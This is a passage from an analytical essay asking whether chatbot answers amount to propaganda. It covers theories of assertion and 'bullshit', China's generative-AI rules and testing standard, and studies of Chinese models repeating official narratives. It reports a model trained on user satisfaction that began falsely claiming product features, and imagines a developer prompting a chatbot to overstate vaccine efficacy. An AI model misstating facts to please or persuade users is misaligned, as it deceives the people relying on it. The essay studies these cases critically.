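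Users normally can't tell which of these parties decided on a political answer. Quaranto and Stanley call propaganda covert, or "black", when its source is hidden, and consider this the more common kind today. Ivy Lee, a founder of public relations, wrote in 1925 that the failure to disclose the source of information was "the essential evil of propaganda". Someone who doesn't know the source can't consider its motives. A chatbot's answer has this problem if it presents a government's required position under the company's name, in the same tone as its other answers. A hidden source isn't enough to make something propaganda, though, since many encyclopedia articles are unsigned.

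### Does a chatbot assert anything?

An actor who shouts "Fire!" on stage is not asserting that there is a fire. Asserting something involves a commitment to its truth. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, gives the example of telling someone that the bank is open on Sundays. The speaker owes the listener a claim that is true and that the speaker had good reason to make. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot can make such a commitment.

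*The Polite Liar* (2025) treats chatbots' statements as assertions, using the example of a model that says "The meeting is at 3 PM" without access to a calendar. Following the philosopher J. L. Austin, it separates the utterance from the act performed in making it (claiming knowledge) and from its effect (the user relies on the claim). The model performs the act without justification. A point the philosopher Teresa Marques makes about AI-generated images could also support this view. She argues that communication depends on conventional practices, which operate whatever the communicators intend. If that is right, a plain statement in reply to a question might count as an assertion because people conventionally use such statements to assert things.

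The main argument on the other side is that chatbots can't be held accountable for what they say. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting is an action that requires moral agency, so anyone who thinks machines can't be responsible for their actions should also deny that they are accountable for their claims. Butlin and Viebahn, whom Löhr quotes, base the argument on credibility. People who often say false things lose the trust of others, which is bad for them. Users can also distrust a chatbot, and its developer can retrain it, but the chatbot has no interests that this could damage.

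Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, reaches a similar conclusion from the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. For Habermas, people who talk to understand each other implicitly claim that their words are true, appropriate and sincere, and they expect to defend these claims if challenged. Monti argues that a chatbot has no experience of the world to check its statements against, no social standing as the user's equal, and no inner states to be sincere about. It also can't take a position on its own rules. If the developer bans certain words, the chatbot can't contest and revise the ban, whereas a journalist at a state newspaper could at least object or resign. A chatbot can print a complaint about its instructions, but Monti would call this a communicative performance without the agency behind it.

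Some philosophers reject a simple yes-or-no answer to whether chatbots make assertions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, understands conversation with a chatbot as make-believe, and others have proposed a category of "proto-assertion". Neri Marsili, in his abstract for the Czech Academy of Sciences workshop, argues that machine utterances satisfy different definitions of assertion to different degrees. This would explain why people feel that chatbots assert things in one sense but not in another. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, likewise thinks the answer depends on which theory of language one uses.

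The dispute over whether chatbots can assert things matters less for propaganda than it seems, because posters and loudspeaker vans can carry propaganda without asserting anything themselves. If chatbots can't assert anything, that is a reason not to call the model a propagandist, but somebody may still be using it as they would a loudspeaker. Users would also have a practical problem, since there may be nobody who owes them an explanation for a false answer.

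### Speaking by proxy

One solution is to say that a chatbot speaks for someone else, much as an absent owner sells a house when someone with power of attorney signs the papers. Green and Michel, quoted by Löhr, say that text-generating systems "produce proxy speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them", and that people and corporations bear the ultimate responsibility. Philip Nickel calls it "absurd" to hold a computer system accountable for a promise or an assertion.

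Löhr agrees that this works for simple transactions. Somebody who orders chocolate through Amazon's voice assistant Alexa has made a contract with Amazon, not with Alexa. But he imagines a later Alexa that talks all day and keeps learning from its owner. If it wrongly says the sun is shining, he thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon to that statement, because Amazon neither controlled nor foresaw it. Amazon would be liable for a defective product if such errors continued for months, and it would have to apologize for racist remarks. But for most of what Alexa said, the user would be entitled to an explanation that no human owed. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to some chatbots or deny that they speak at all, and he prefers to extend it.

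His objection depends on the developer's lack of control, so it is weaker when the developer steered the answer. If a company instructs its raters to reward the Chinese government's official position on Taiwan, it still can't predict the exact wording of each answer. But a minister who gives a spokesman talking points can't predict his exact words either, and we still attribute the message to the minister. The proxy account therefore fits mandated and favored viewpoints much better than absorbed ones, which the developer may not know about.

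When the company acts under compulsion, it also matters whose proxy the chatbot is. Sparrow and Flenady warn against holding people responsible for claims they have not asserted. An engineer who trains a chatbot to say a required sentence while privately thinking it false may not have asserted it. It seems more accurate to say that the state speaks through the company and its chatbot, though the company remains responsible for agreeing to carry the message.

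### Text without concern for truth

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to depart from it. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he wrote that the bullshitter may not intend to deceive anyone about the facts, but necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

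Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this to chatbots. They object to calling false answers lies or "hallucinations" because both words suggest that the system is trying to represent the world, whereas they say language models are designed only to appear to do so. They distinguish *soft* bullshit, which lacks concern for truth, from *hard* bullshit, which also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. It produces the hard kind only if it has intentions, and they suggest, more tentatively, that its design might give it intentions.

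Liang and colleagues tried to measure indifference to truth. They ask a model about many statements and record *p*, the probability it gives to each being true, and *y*, which is 1 if the model claims that the statement is true and 0 if it claims that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. It equals the difference between the average *p* of the statements claimed as true and of those claimed as false, divided by the standard deviation of *p* and multiplied by √(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the share of statements claimed as true.

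Suppose a model labels half of the statements true, and the standard deviation of *p* is 0.35. If *p* averages 0.8 for the statements it labels true and 0.2 for those it labels false, *r* is about 0.86 and the index is about 0.14, so the model's claims closely follow its estimates. With averages of 0.55 and 0.45, the index rises to 0.86. A systematic liar would have a correlation near −1 and therefore a low index, which agrees with Frankfurt's view that liars pay attention to the truth.

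In one experiment, Liang and colleagues used 1,200 scenarios in which an AI assistant helps someone shop. The assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information about it. Before training to maximize immediate user satisfaction, Meta's small model Llama-3-8b claimed the product had the feature in 20.9 percent of cases where it had no information and 11.8 percent of cases where it had information that the feature was missing. After the training, these figures were 84.5 and 67.9 percent. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

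That training rewarded customer satisfaction, and false sales claims increased without anyone having to tell the model to lie. This is good evidence that a developer's goal can affect how truthful answers are without an explicit instruction, but it comes from small, old models and a reward that did not account for whether customers later regretted their purchases. Liang and colleagues also report that vague phrases such as "many experts say" were the most common form of bullshit in political answers. That finding is less certain, because human judges often disagreed about which forms an answer contained.

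Propagandists, like bullshitters, are indifferent to truth. As Quaranto and Stanley explain, they use true claims when those are the more effective way to reach their goal. But soft bullshit doesn't require a goal, since a chatbot that invents a film's starting time is indifferent to truth without promoting anything. The Bullshit Index can't reveal a political goal, because a model could score close to 1 either by affirming official positions regardless of its own estimates or by answering at random. To find such a goal, one has to look at the people who trained or instructed the model.

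### Intending to persuade, and believing the message

Intent is what a speaker is trying to achieve, and sincerity is whether the speaker believes the message. A missionary believes what he is trying to persuade others of, while a hostage who reads out a prepared statement may neither believe it nor want anyone else to. A speaker can also try to persuade others of something he doesn't believe.

A developer that complies with a censorship law may resemble the hostage, because it wants to satisfy an inspector and might not care what users think about Taiwan. Quaranto and Stanley describe a similar change of audience in what sociologists call bureaucratic propaganda. A police department compiles crime statistics to justify its budget to officials, with no express intention to mislead the public. When the news media publish the figures, readers take them as an objective measure of how much danger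 they are in. Similarly, an answer written for an inspector can reach millions of users as information. If propaganda requires an intention to persuade those users, the government that made the rule may have that intention even if the company does not. Another speaker at the Czech workshop, Tuğba Yoldaş, argues that AI-enabled propaganda need not involve an identifiable agent or deliberate communicative intent, and that accounts based on intent must therefore change. Someone who thinks intent is essential will say that such messages are a different problem and should have a different name.

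In his 2015 book, Stanley argues that propaganda can be sincere, because a flawed ideology can prevent propagandists from seeing that their message conflicts with the ideal it invokes. Quaranto and Stanley cite an 1852 speech in which Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, wondered how the founders of the United States could revere liberty yet tolerate slavery. He answered that they accepted stereotypes that justified racial hierarchy. A slaveholder could sincerely praise American liberty and still help to make slavery look compatible with a free country.

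An obvious reply is that sincere advocacy is not propaganda. Campaigners for a higher minimum wage, for example, say what they believe and try to convince others. If they are propagandists, so is nearly everyone who takes part in politics, and the word no longer distinguishes manipulative messages from ordinary ones.

This reply is right about many advocates because, like the campaigners, they are open about their aim and give reasons that listeners can check. Their sincerity has little to do with it. An equally sincere campaigner might suppress every study that found job losses because he was sure that such studies must be wrong. Stanley can call him a propagandist without saying the same of the others, and so can Bonard and colleagues if he knew or should have known that his message was misleading. Sincerity does affect blame, since we usually judge a deluded speaker less harshly than a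 cynical one.

A sincerity test would also give odd results for chatbots. Musk is presumably sincere in wanting to bring Grok closer to his own views, so the test would exempt any resulting answers, however misleading. An official line about Taiwan could become propaganda, or stop being propaganda, when one official replaced another, even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same. Users also have no practical way to find out what the relevant official believes.

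### Falsehoods told for the audience's good

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes a "noble lie" for an ideal city. The citizens are to believe that they grew inside the earth and that a god mixed gold, silver, or iron and bronze into their souls, fitting them for different ranks. The story is supposed to make them care for the city and one another. Socrates hopes that in time even the rulers will believe it. They would then repeat it sincerely, but it would still serve the same purpose.

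One way to defend such a speaker is to deny that the message is propaganda. Under the psychologist Leonard Doob's definition, propaganda must serve ends that a society considers unscientific or of doubtful value. Quaranto and Stanley note that, by this standard, frightening warnings on cigarette packets aren't propaganda if it is in the public interest for people to stop smoking. But almost every propagandist claims to serve the public interest, so people would have to settle the political dispute before they could decide whether a message is propaganda.

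The other defense is that the messages are propaganda but are justified. Marlin suggests that rational citizens who accept the need to defend their country might freely agree to hear wartime atrocity stories meant to strengthen the troops' resolve, because an army with fewer qualms is more likely to win. Stanley suggests that the public has tacitly permitted a health ministry to use dire warnings about smoking. Both are answering the objection that propaganda violates people's autonomy by steering them toward an end without engaging their reason, which is much weaker if people have consented.

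Consent is harder to establish with a chatbot. Voters can replace the government that runs a health ministry, but they have no such control over a private developer. Users can't agree to an instruction they don't know about, and publishing it may make it ineffective, since people who know that a chatbot exaggerates will discount what it tells them. Individual users can still consent, for example by asking a chatbot to make every cigarette sound as dreadful as possible because they are trying to quit smoking.

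### An overconfident answer about a vaccine

Suppose trials indicate that a new vaccine prevents about 80 percent of hospital admissions from a disease. The true figure could plausibly be between 60 and 90 percent, and researchers are still investigating a possible effect on the heart. A chatbot's developer finds that users who read all this conclude that the vaccine barely works, so it writes a system prompt telling the chatbot to say "95 percent" and not to mention the possible heart effect. Users now typically believe the figure is near 80 percent, and more of them get vaccinated.

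The chatbot's answer may be soft bullshit, produced without concern for the truth, but the developer is acting as a liar does, because it knows the evidence and has calculated how far to depart from it. If the chatbot speaks as the developer's proxy, the developer has told this lie to every user who asks.

Its defenders can argue that a message should be judged by the beliefs it produces. Bonard and colleagues already look beyond the literal words when they count Walton's bulletin, which is accurate but can mislead, as defective. By the same reasoning, perhaps a false percentage can inform listeners if they automatically discount it to about the right level.

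Critics can answer that this holds only for the typical user. Someone who takes the answer literally will expect too much protection, and someone with a heart condition won't get the information they most need. Even users who arrive at 80 percent have no good grounds for their belief, because they reached it by discounting an invented number, and they won't know how to revise it when a better trial appears. The developer could avoid these serious problems by finding a clearer way to explain the real figures.

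Whether the answer is propaganda depends on the definition. Marlin's covers it, because the developer is systematically preventing a large audience from making an adequately informed judgment, although Marlin might consider it justified. Doob's excludes it if vaccination is good for the society. Ross would find an epistemic defect and an intention to persuade, as would Bonard and colleagues, but their definitions also require a political cause. By those definitions, the answer is propaganda if the developer wants to help a government win a vote on compulsory vaccination, but only a paternalistic lie if it just wants fewer people in hospital. Hyska's condition probably isn't met if each user is only deciding whether to have an injection.

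Suppose a developer wants to prevent rumors of fraud, so it tells its chatbot to announce a candidate's victory as certain while officials are still counting 4 percent of the ballots, and the candidate does win. For Bonard and colleagues, this would still count as propaganda despite the good motive and the correct result, because the developer knowingly claimed more certainty than the evidence supported, and did so for a clearly political purpose, to influence how the public received an election. Hyska's condition may be met as well, because the announcement could keep the losing side from organizing a challenge. If the developer had honestly mistaken a projection for the final count, Bonard and colleagues would ask whether it should have checked.

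## What does China require chatbots to say, and what do they say?

China publishes its rules for chatbots, so its mandated viewpoints are easier to trace than a private owner's instructions. The main text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with other government bodies in July 2023, and they took effect on August 15. They set a general political duty and a list of prohibitions, but don't supply sentences about Taiwan or Tibet for chatbots to repeat. A technical standard explains how to test for violations.

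### Article 4 of the Interim Measures

Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* covers both the provision and the use of these services. In AGORA's English translation, services must comply with existing laws, "respect social mores, ethics, and morality", and "Uphold the Core Socialist Values". The law firm Sidley's translation (2023) uses "adhere to" instead of "uphold".

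The Communist Party promotes twelve core socialist values, in three groups:

- For the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony.
- For society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law.
- For individuals: patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship.

Few people would object to most of these values, and the duty to uphold them is too vague to determine the answer to any particular question. A chatbot that praised competitive elections could claim to uphold at least two of them. But the Party decides what the words mean, and it considers democracy compatible with its permanent rule.

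The same clause more specifically bans content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the national image, encourages separatism, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bans promoting terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, as well as "false and harmful" information. Many governments forbid some of these things, but the ban on harming the national image is more unusual because accurate information can harm that image. For example, an accurate account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square harms the image of the government that ordered the troops in.

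Under the CAC's draft of April 2023, AI-generated content itself should "embody" the core socialist values, as Hong Kong Free Press (2023) reported. Read literally, this would require even an answer about a tax form to display those values. The later wording, "uphold", is easier to satisfy, because a company can uphold the values across its whole service by keeping out answers that violate them. The draft already contained most of the prohibitions, so the change mainly made the positive duty less demanding.

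The Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public, so they don't cover an American company that runs a downloaded Chinese model for American customers. The required answers can still reach those customers if the model's developer releases the same weights at home and abroad. China has had separate rules for human-like AI services since July 15, 2026.

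### How a chatbot passes the test

Article 17 of the Measures requires a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. A technical document from early 2024 gave companies a clear standard for this assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization. The current version is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the standard's drafters, along with Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek, which have to pass the tests themselves.

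The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "socialist core values", and its eight entries closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. Testers look for those eight kinds of content but don't check whether the chatbot promotes friendship or the rule of law, so in practice the positive duty becomes another prohibition. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to individuals' rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

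Testing begins with the training data. Before collecting text from a source, such as a website, the provider checks a random sample. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the provider must not use that source. The provider checks another sample after collection and then filters all the remaining data. A foreign newspaper that often criticizes the Chinese government could fail, depending on how the provider classifies its articles. By restricting the training data, the mandate may influence a model's viewpoint even if no one at the company wrote it.

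The rules for post-training are similar. The people who write or rate sample answers must pass an assessment that includes the relevant laws. At least one reviewer must approve each item in the data used to teach a model which answers are safe.

The provider also builds a library of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and updates it every week. Each of the eight political and public-order risks needs at least 200 keywords. The provider keeps a separate bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates it every month. Testers read the model's answers to 1,000 of these questions, then use software to check the answers to another sample of 1,000. At least 90 percent of the answers must be free of every listed risk.

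Two further question banks test refusals. One contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the other at least 500 that it should answer. The second bank must cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". In a sample of 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first and no more than 15 (5 percent) from the second.

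| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data | Random sample, before and after collection | No more than 5 percent illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data | 4,000 items by hand, 10 percent of the data by software | 96 percent acceptable by hand, 98 percent by software |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand, 1,000 by software | 90 percent free of all 31 risks |
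| Questions to refuse | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions to answer | 300 | No more than 5 percent refused |

The refusal limit stops a company from avoiding violations by having its chatbot refuse every question about China. If a question in the second bank asks how China chooses its leaders, the chatbot has to answer, but an answer that harms the national image would count against it in the content test. It could give a dry description of the National People's Congress or repeat the government's own account of the system. The standard doesn't require the official wording, but a cautious company might prefer it because an inspector is unlikely to mark the government's own phrases as a violation.

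Some of these pass marks are more binding than others. The 5 percent limit on bad data and the 90 percent mark for answers are in the main text, while the refusal percentages and the sizes of the question banks are in an appendix labeled "for reference". The letters "GB/T" mark the standard as formally recommended. But its introduction says it supports filing, testing and evaluation, so a company that ignored it would need another way to satisfy the regulator. CSET's editors question how far China can enforce the stricter provisions when its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

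Officials and outside evaluators can use the same tests as the companies, with methods from the appendix such as inspecting records and typing questions into the public service. After launch, the provider must watch what users type, suspend service to people who repeatedly enter forbidden material, and employ monitors who keep up with national policy. It must also reassess the model after important updates, so a model that once passed can become stricter when the policy or the question bank changes.

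### DeepSeek's answers in 2025

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, and its successor R1-0528, released that May, show how different such answers can be. China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, compared the two versions using its own questions as well as results from the nonprofit SpeechMap.ai. SpeechMap had asked several models 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects in Chinese, English and Finnish. An AI model then classified each response as a complete answer, an evasion or a refusal.

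In Chinese, DeepSeek's earlier V3 model answered 52 percent of the questions completely. The first R1 answered 30 percent and R1-0528 only 2 percent, or one question out of 50. Most of R1-0528's other answers were evasions, many of them full of political statements. When the researchers asked their own questions, the model wrote that "Tibet is an inalienable part of China" and credited Xi Jinping's leadership with helping to realize the "Chinese dream". When asked about the South China Sea, the first R1 had listed the territorial disputes in some detail, but R1-0528 began by defending China's claims and then praised its approach as peaceful.

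These figures show a large change in one company's product, but not how often R1-0528 repeated the official line, because "evasive" also covers answers that only avoid the question. In English, by contrast, R1-0528 was slightly more open than its predecessor. Even in English, though, both versions claimed that Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian-administered state, had belonged to China "since ancient times".

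China Media Project thinks that DeepSeek's success led to closer political supervision. DeepSeek's founder met Premier Li Qiang in January 2025 and attended a meeting with Xi in February, and by the end of that month 72 local governments were adapting its models. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody has published an order from an official. DeepSeek might have tightened its answers on its own to win government customers, which would make the viewpoint hard to classify as either mandated or favored.

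In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and newer V3.1 against four American models, OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to i-HLS, a security news site, the political part of the test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

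The ratio sounds more dramatic than the rates behind it. For V3.1, TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives rates of 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese, against 2 to 3 percent for American models. The results also call for some political caution, because CAISI was carrying out a presidential plan to evaluate "adversary" AI, and in the announcement the Secretary of Commerce said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". However, they agree with SpeechMap's results, which also show stricter political control in Chinese.

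CAISI's measure is useful for the dispute over propaganda because it counts narratives that the agency judged inaccurate or misleading, which is close to what Ross means by an epistemic defect. But a chatbot could lean heavily toward China on Ozerov's scale by repeating accurate official statements.

CAISI later added questions and retested several models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a November 2025 model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Party's talking points, roughly the same as R1-0528. In English they agreed with 7 percent, and in Spanish and Arabic with even fewer. CAISI calls this a measure of censorship, although the score measures agreement with the talking points. It also warns that the new scores are not comparable with those from September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*,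 published in May 2026, covers only capability and cost.

### Tests in 2026

Independent tests in 2026 found large differences among Chinese models that are subject to the same law. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) put 32 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese to each of four models, and people reviewed the 128 answers. Alibaba's Qwen used official framing in 30 of its 32 answers (94 percent) and DeepSeek in 25 (78 percent). DeepSeek also made factual errors in about a third of its answers. GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, mostly answered accurately. The reviewers largely agreed with one another, but 32 prompts is a small sample. In another part of the study, several models appeared to refuse Chinese political questions selectively when tested on 8 prompts, but the pattern was no longer clear with 32.

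In October 2026, Ozerov reported on a test in which Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions in several languages. A later version of GLM, GLM-5.3 Flash, answered "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, then described extensive documentation by the United Nations, journalists and researchers. A Chinese company can therefore release a model that contradicts the government, though its public service in China might not do the same. Reporters Without Borders claims in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that the authorities leave chatbots little room to deviate from the official script. The GLM results suggest that developers have more freedom, at least in the versions that researchers tested.

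The German AI company Aleph Alpha published less favorable results on September 28, 2026. It tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. Only 17 to 41 percent of the answers were balanced, depending on the model, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech report. The rest repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. Aleph Alpha competes with the companies it tested, and a Chinese official would dispute its judgment of which answers were balanced, but the large number of topics makes it harder to blame the result on a few badly chosen questions.

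*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six Chinese models with ten questions about Taiwan in both Chinese and English, and all six failed. MiniMax M2 did best, with five acceptable answers in Chinese and six in English, while Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek R1 had none in either language. In one passage of its displayed reasoning, R1 wrote that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". This suggests that the official position affects how the model composes its answer and isn't only imposed by an output filter. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to reason this way. The study also proposes that stronger reasoning makes censorship more thorough, but its evidence is that R1 did worse than an earlier DeepSeek model, and their results could differ for many other reasons.

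A different host can change a model's answers, as with Perplexity's version of DeepSeek. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects with those of other models, most of them Western. R1 differed significantly from the others, but a version running on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out. R1's unusual answers were specific to questions about China, and something about how Amazon offered the model apparently removed them.

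Official positions can also disappear when another developer trains a new model from a Chinese one. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that an open DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A second model, which another developer had distilled from the first, said the evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

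Several studies find that Chinese models state the official line more often when people ask in Chinese. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) suggests that the regulator's greater concern with the domestic public is at most part of the reason. It reports 21,708 trials of models that accept images as well as text, with two American models judging the answers. State-aligned framing appeared in about 16 percent of answers to Chinese prompts and 6 percent of answers to English ones. Every model used such framing more often in Chinese, and the increase was nearly the same size whatever the model's country of origin. China's tests can't directly explain the increase in foreign models. Chinese-language training text probably accounts for some of it, which would make that part an absorbed viewpoint.

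Other answers look more like the result of steering. In July 2026, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition politics and ethnic minorities in other countries. Its paper *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports that some models often stopped discussing the country in question and recited China's official positions instead. Ordinary Chinese writing about a foreign country rarely does this. It is more likely that post-training taught the models to answer questions on certain subjects with set phrases, which they then used too widely.

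Chinese chatbots sometimes state China's official view when the user hasn't asked for it. *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* describes an Estonian test in which someone asked DeepSeek about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. The model vaguely acknowledged international concern and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". In a milder example, Colville writes in *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army* that there is proof Alibaba's models are broadly trained to give foreigners "positive messaging" about China. Positive messages need not be false, and an American tourist board produces them too. They are more misleading when they displace an answer to what the user asked.

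### Guidance of opinion and *xuanchuan*

The Chinese government defends the rules on grounds of public order. The 2023 draft required AI companies to respect "social morality and public order", and Article 3 of the final Measures gives development and security equal weight. This defense draws on an older Party doctrine, the "guidance of public opinion", which became central to media policy after the 1989 protests. Under this doctrine, the media should lead people toward a correct understanding of events, because confusion can threaten stability. A chatbot that invents a massacre, or spreads a rumor about an ethnic group, could do serious harm before anyone corrected it. On this view, a government responsible for preventing such harm has a duty to supervise what chatbots say.

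The Chinese word usually translated as "propaganda" is *xuanchuan*. Its two characters mean roughly "announce" and "pass on", and people use the word for public health campaigns and film promotion as well as political messages. Like the older English sense of "propaganda", it doesn't imply deceit. In the late 1990s the Party's Central Propaganda Department began calling itself the Publicity Department in English but kept *xuanchuan* in its Chinese name. A Chinese official could therefore agree that a chatbot does *xuanchuan* but deny that it spreads propaganda in the modern English sense.

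This explains why the official might not be embarrassed by the work, but the word's neutrality is not evidence that the messages are honest. An anti-smoking campaign and a denial that detention camps exist can both be *xuanchuan*. Anyone who uses "propaganda" as a criticism still has to say what is wrong with the denial that isn't wrong with the campaign.

Critics say the rules protect the Party from its own public. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* argues that the law builds the Party's ideology into chatbots, which reinforce official narratives and suppress dissent, even for users abroad. CSET points out in its translation of a related draft standard for training data that the Chinese idea of "safety" includes censoring criticism of the Party. Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek and Baidu about their data sources and moderation policies but received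 no answers.

The public-order argument gives a government good reason to stop a chatbot from encouraging ethnic violence, but much less reason to stop it from accurately criticizing officials, unless one assumes that such criticism is a form of disorder. It also can't easily justify telling a reader in another country that there is no evidence of Uyghur detention, since that reader's opinion has little effect on order in China. A defender could reply that the developer released the same model everywhere. That might clear the company of targeting foreigners, but the answer would still be misleading.

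### Which conditions of propaganda the mandate meets

The definitions of propaganda apply to the answers chatbots give because of a regulation, since the regulation itself is not a message to the public. Those answers plainly serve a political cause, as the definitions require, when they defend the socialist system, national unity or the national image. They also reach a large and socially significant audience. The national standard mainly covers services with "public opinion–shaping attributes or social mobilization capabilities", so the regulator selects services for their possible influence on the public.

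The effort is also deliberate and systematic, as Jowett and O'Donnell's definition of propaganda requires. Companies filter data, train raters, maintain question banks and retest models to meet the state's demands. Jowett and O'Donnell would call the result persuasion if it served the audience as well as the state. Whether it does depends on whether one accepts the official case for stability.

Whether anyone intends to persuade users is more debatable. Article 4 mostly forbids content, and a government might ban a subject only to keep people from discussing it. But the doctrine of guidance is meant to shape what people believe, and the limit on refusals makes chatbots answer questions about China's system and image. Both suggest that the state, if not the company, wants to persuade users. The case is strongest for a formula such as R1-0528's statement on Tibet, and weaker for a bland description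 that happens not to criticize the government.

Each answer has to be checked separately for an epistemic defect. Denying that there is evidence of detention camps is misleading on any ordinary reading of that evidence. "Tibet is an inalienable part of China" is harder to classify because it mixes a fact about who governs Tibet with a claim about who should, though it would mislead by implication if it were the whole answer to a question about Tibetan grievances. GLM's reply on human rights has no obvious defect and doesn't express the mandated viewpoint. Bonard and colleagues also require that someone knew or should have known about the defect. Officials who ban content for harming the national image, with no exception for accurate content, would struggle to claim they had never considered that the resulting answers might be defective.

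The crudest answers may not meet Marlin's condition that the message bypass people's informed and reflective judgment. A user who asks about a border dispute and receives a slogan can usually tell that something is wrong, and China Media Project suggests that such clumsy prose could make people distrust the product. Huang's account of hard propaganda fits these answers better, since a slogan from an otherwise capable chatbot can remind users how far the state's control extends.

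Hyska would ask whether the answers affect people's capacity to act together. The regulator's concern with "social mobilization" suggests that it wants some answers to affect this capacity. An answer that persuades Chinese workers that a protest movement has no support could discourage them from joining it, but the same answer probably wouldn't affect what a reader in Finland does with other people.

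## Is refusing to answer, or leaving things out, propaganda?

China's rules for chatbots mostly forbid content, so companies often comply by making their chatbots say less. People usually call this censorship and distinguish it from propaganda, which supplies messages rather than removing them. On this view, a chatbot that declines to discuss the 1989 killings in Beijing is a tool of censorship, and only one that recites an official position could be spreading propaganda.

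The definitions give this distinction some support, since nearly all of them describe a kind of communication. Ross's model, for example, requires a defective message, and a blank response contains no message to assess. The distinction also keeps the word "propaganda" from covering everything a government withholds, such as the location of its submarines.

### Censorship that adds messages

The political scientist Margaret Roberts gives a reason to doubt the distinction in *Censored*, her 2018 book about the Chinese internet. She describes three ways to censor:

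- *Fear* deters people from sharing or seeking information by threatening to punish them. It works only if they know about the threat.
- *Friction* makes information slower or harder to get, for instance by blocking a website. Determined people can still find it, but most have other things to do.
- *Flooding* buries information under other material that the government publishes or pays for.

Flooding consists entirely of messages. If dozens of newspapers print the same official article on the day of a scandal, the article promotes the government and crowds out reports of the scandal. In 2017, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts estimated that people working for the Chinese government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. Most praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics.

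Chatbots can censor in similar ways. Users who keep entering blocked questions may lose their accounts, which gives them a reason for fear. A refusal creates friction because the user has to look elsewhere. Pan and Xu follow Roberts in treating a completely wrong answer as censorship too, since it makes correct information harder to obtain. Flooding has no exact equivalent, because the user sees one reply instead of thousands of posts, but a long description of official achievements can replace the answer the user wanted. Such a reply both withholds information and promotes the government, so calling it censorship doesn't settle whether it is also propaganda.

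### When leaving something out misleads

Silence is different from a half-truth. In *Macquarie v. Moab*, a 2024 ruling on what companies must tell investors, the US Supreme Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them that he had dessert. Unlike silence, the mention of dessert probably leads the parents to picture a single slice.

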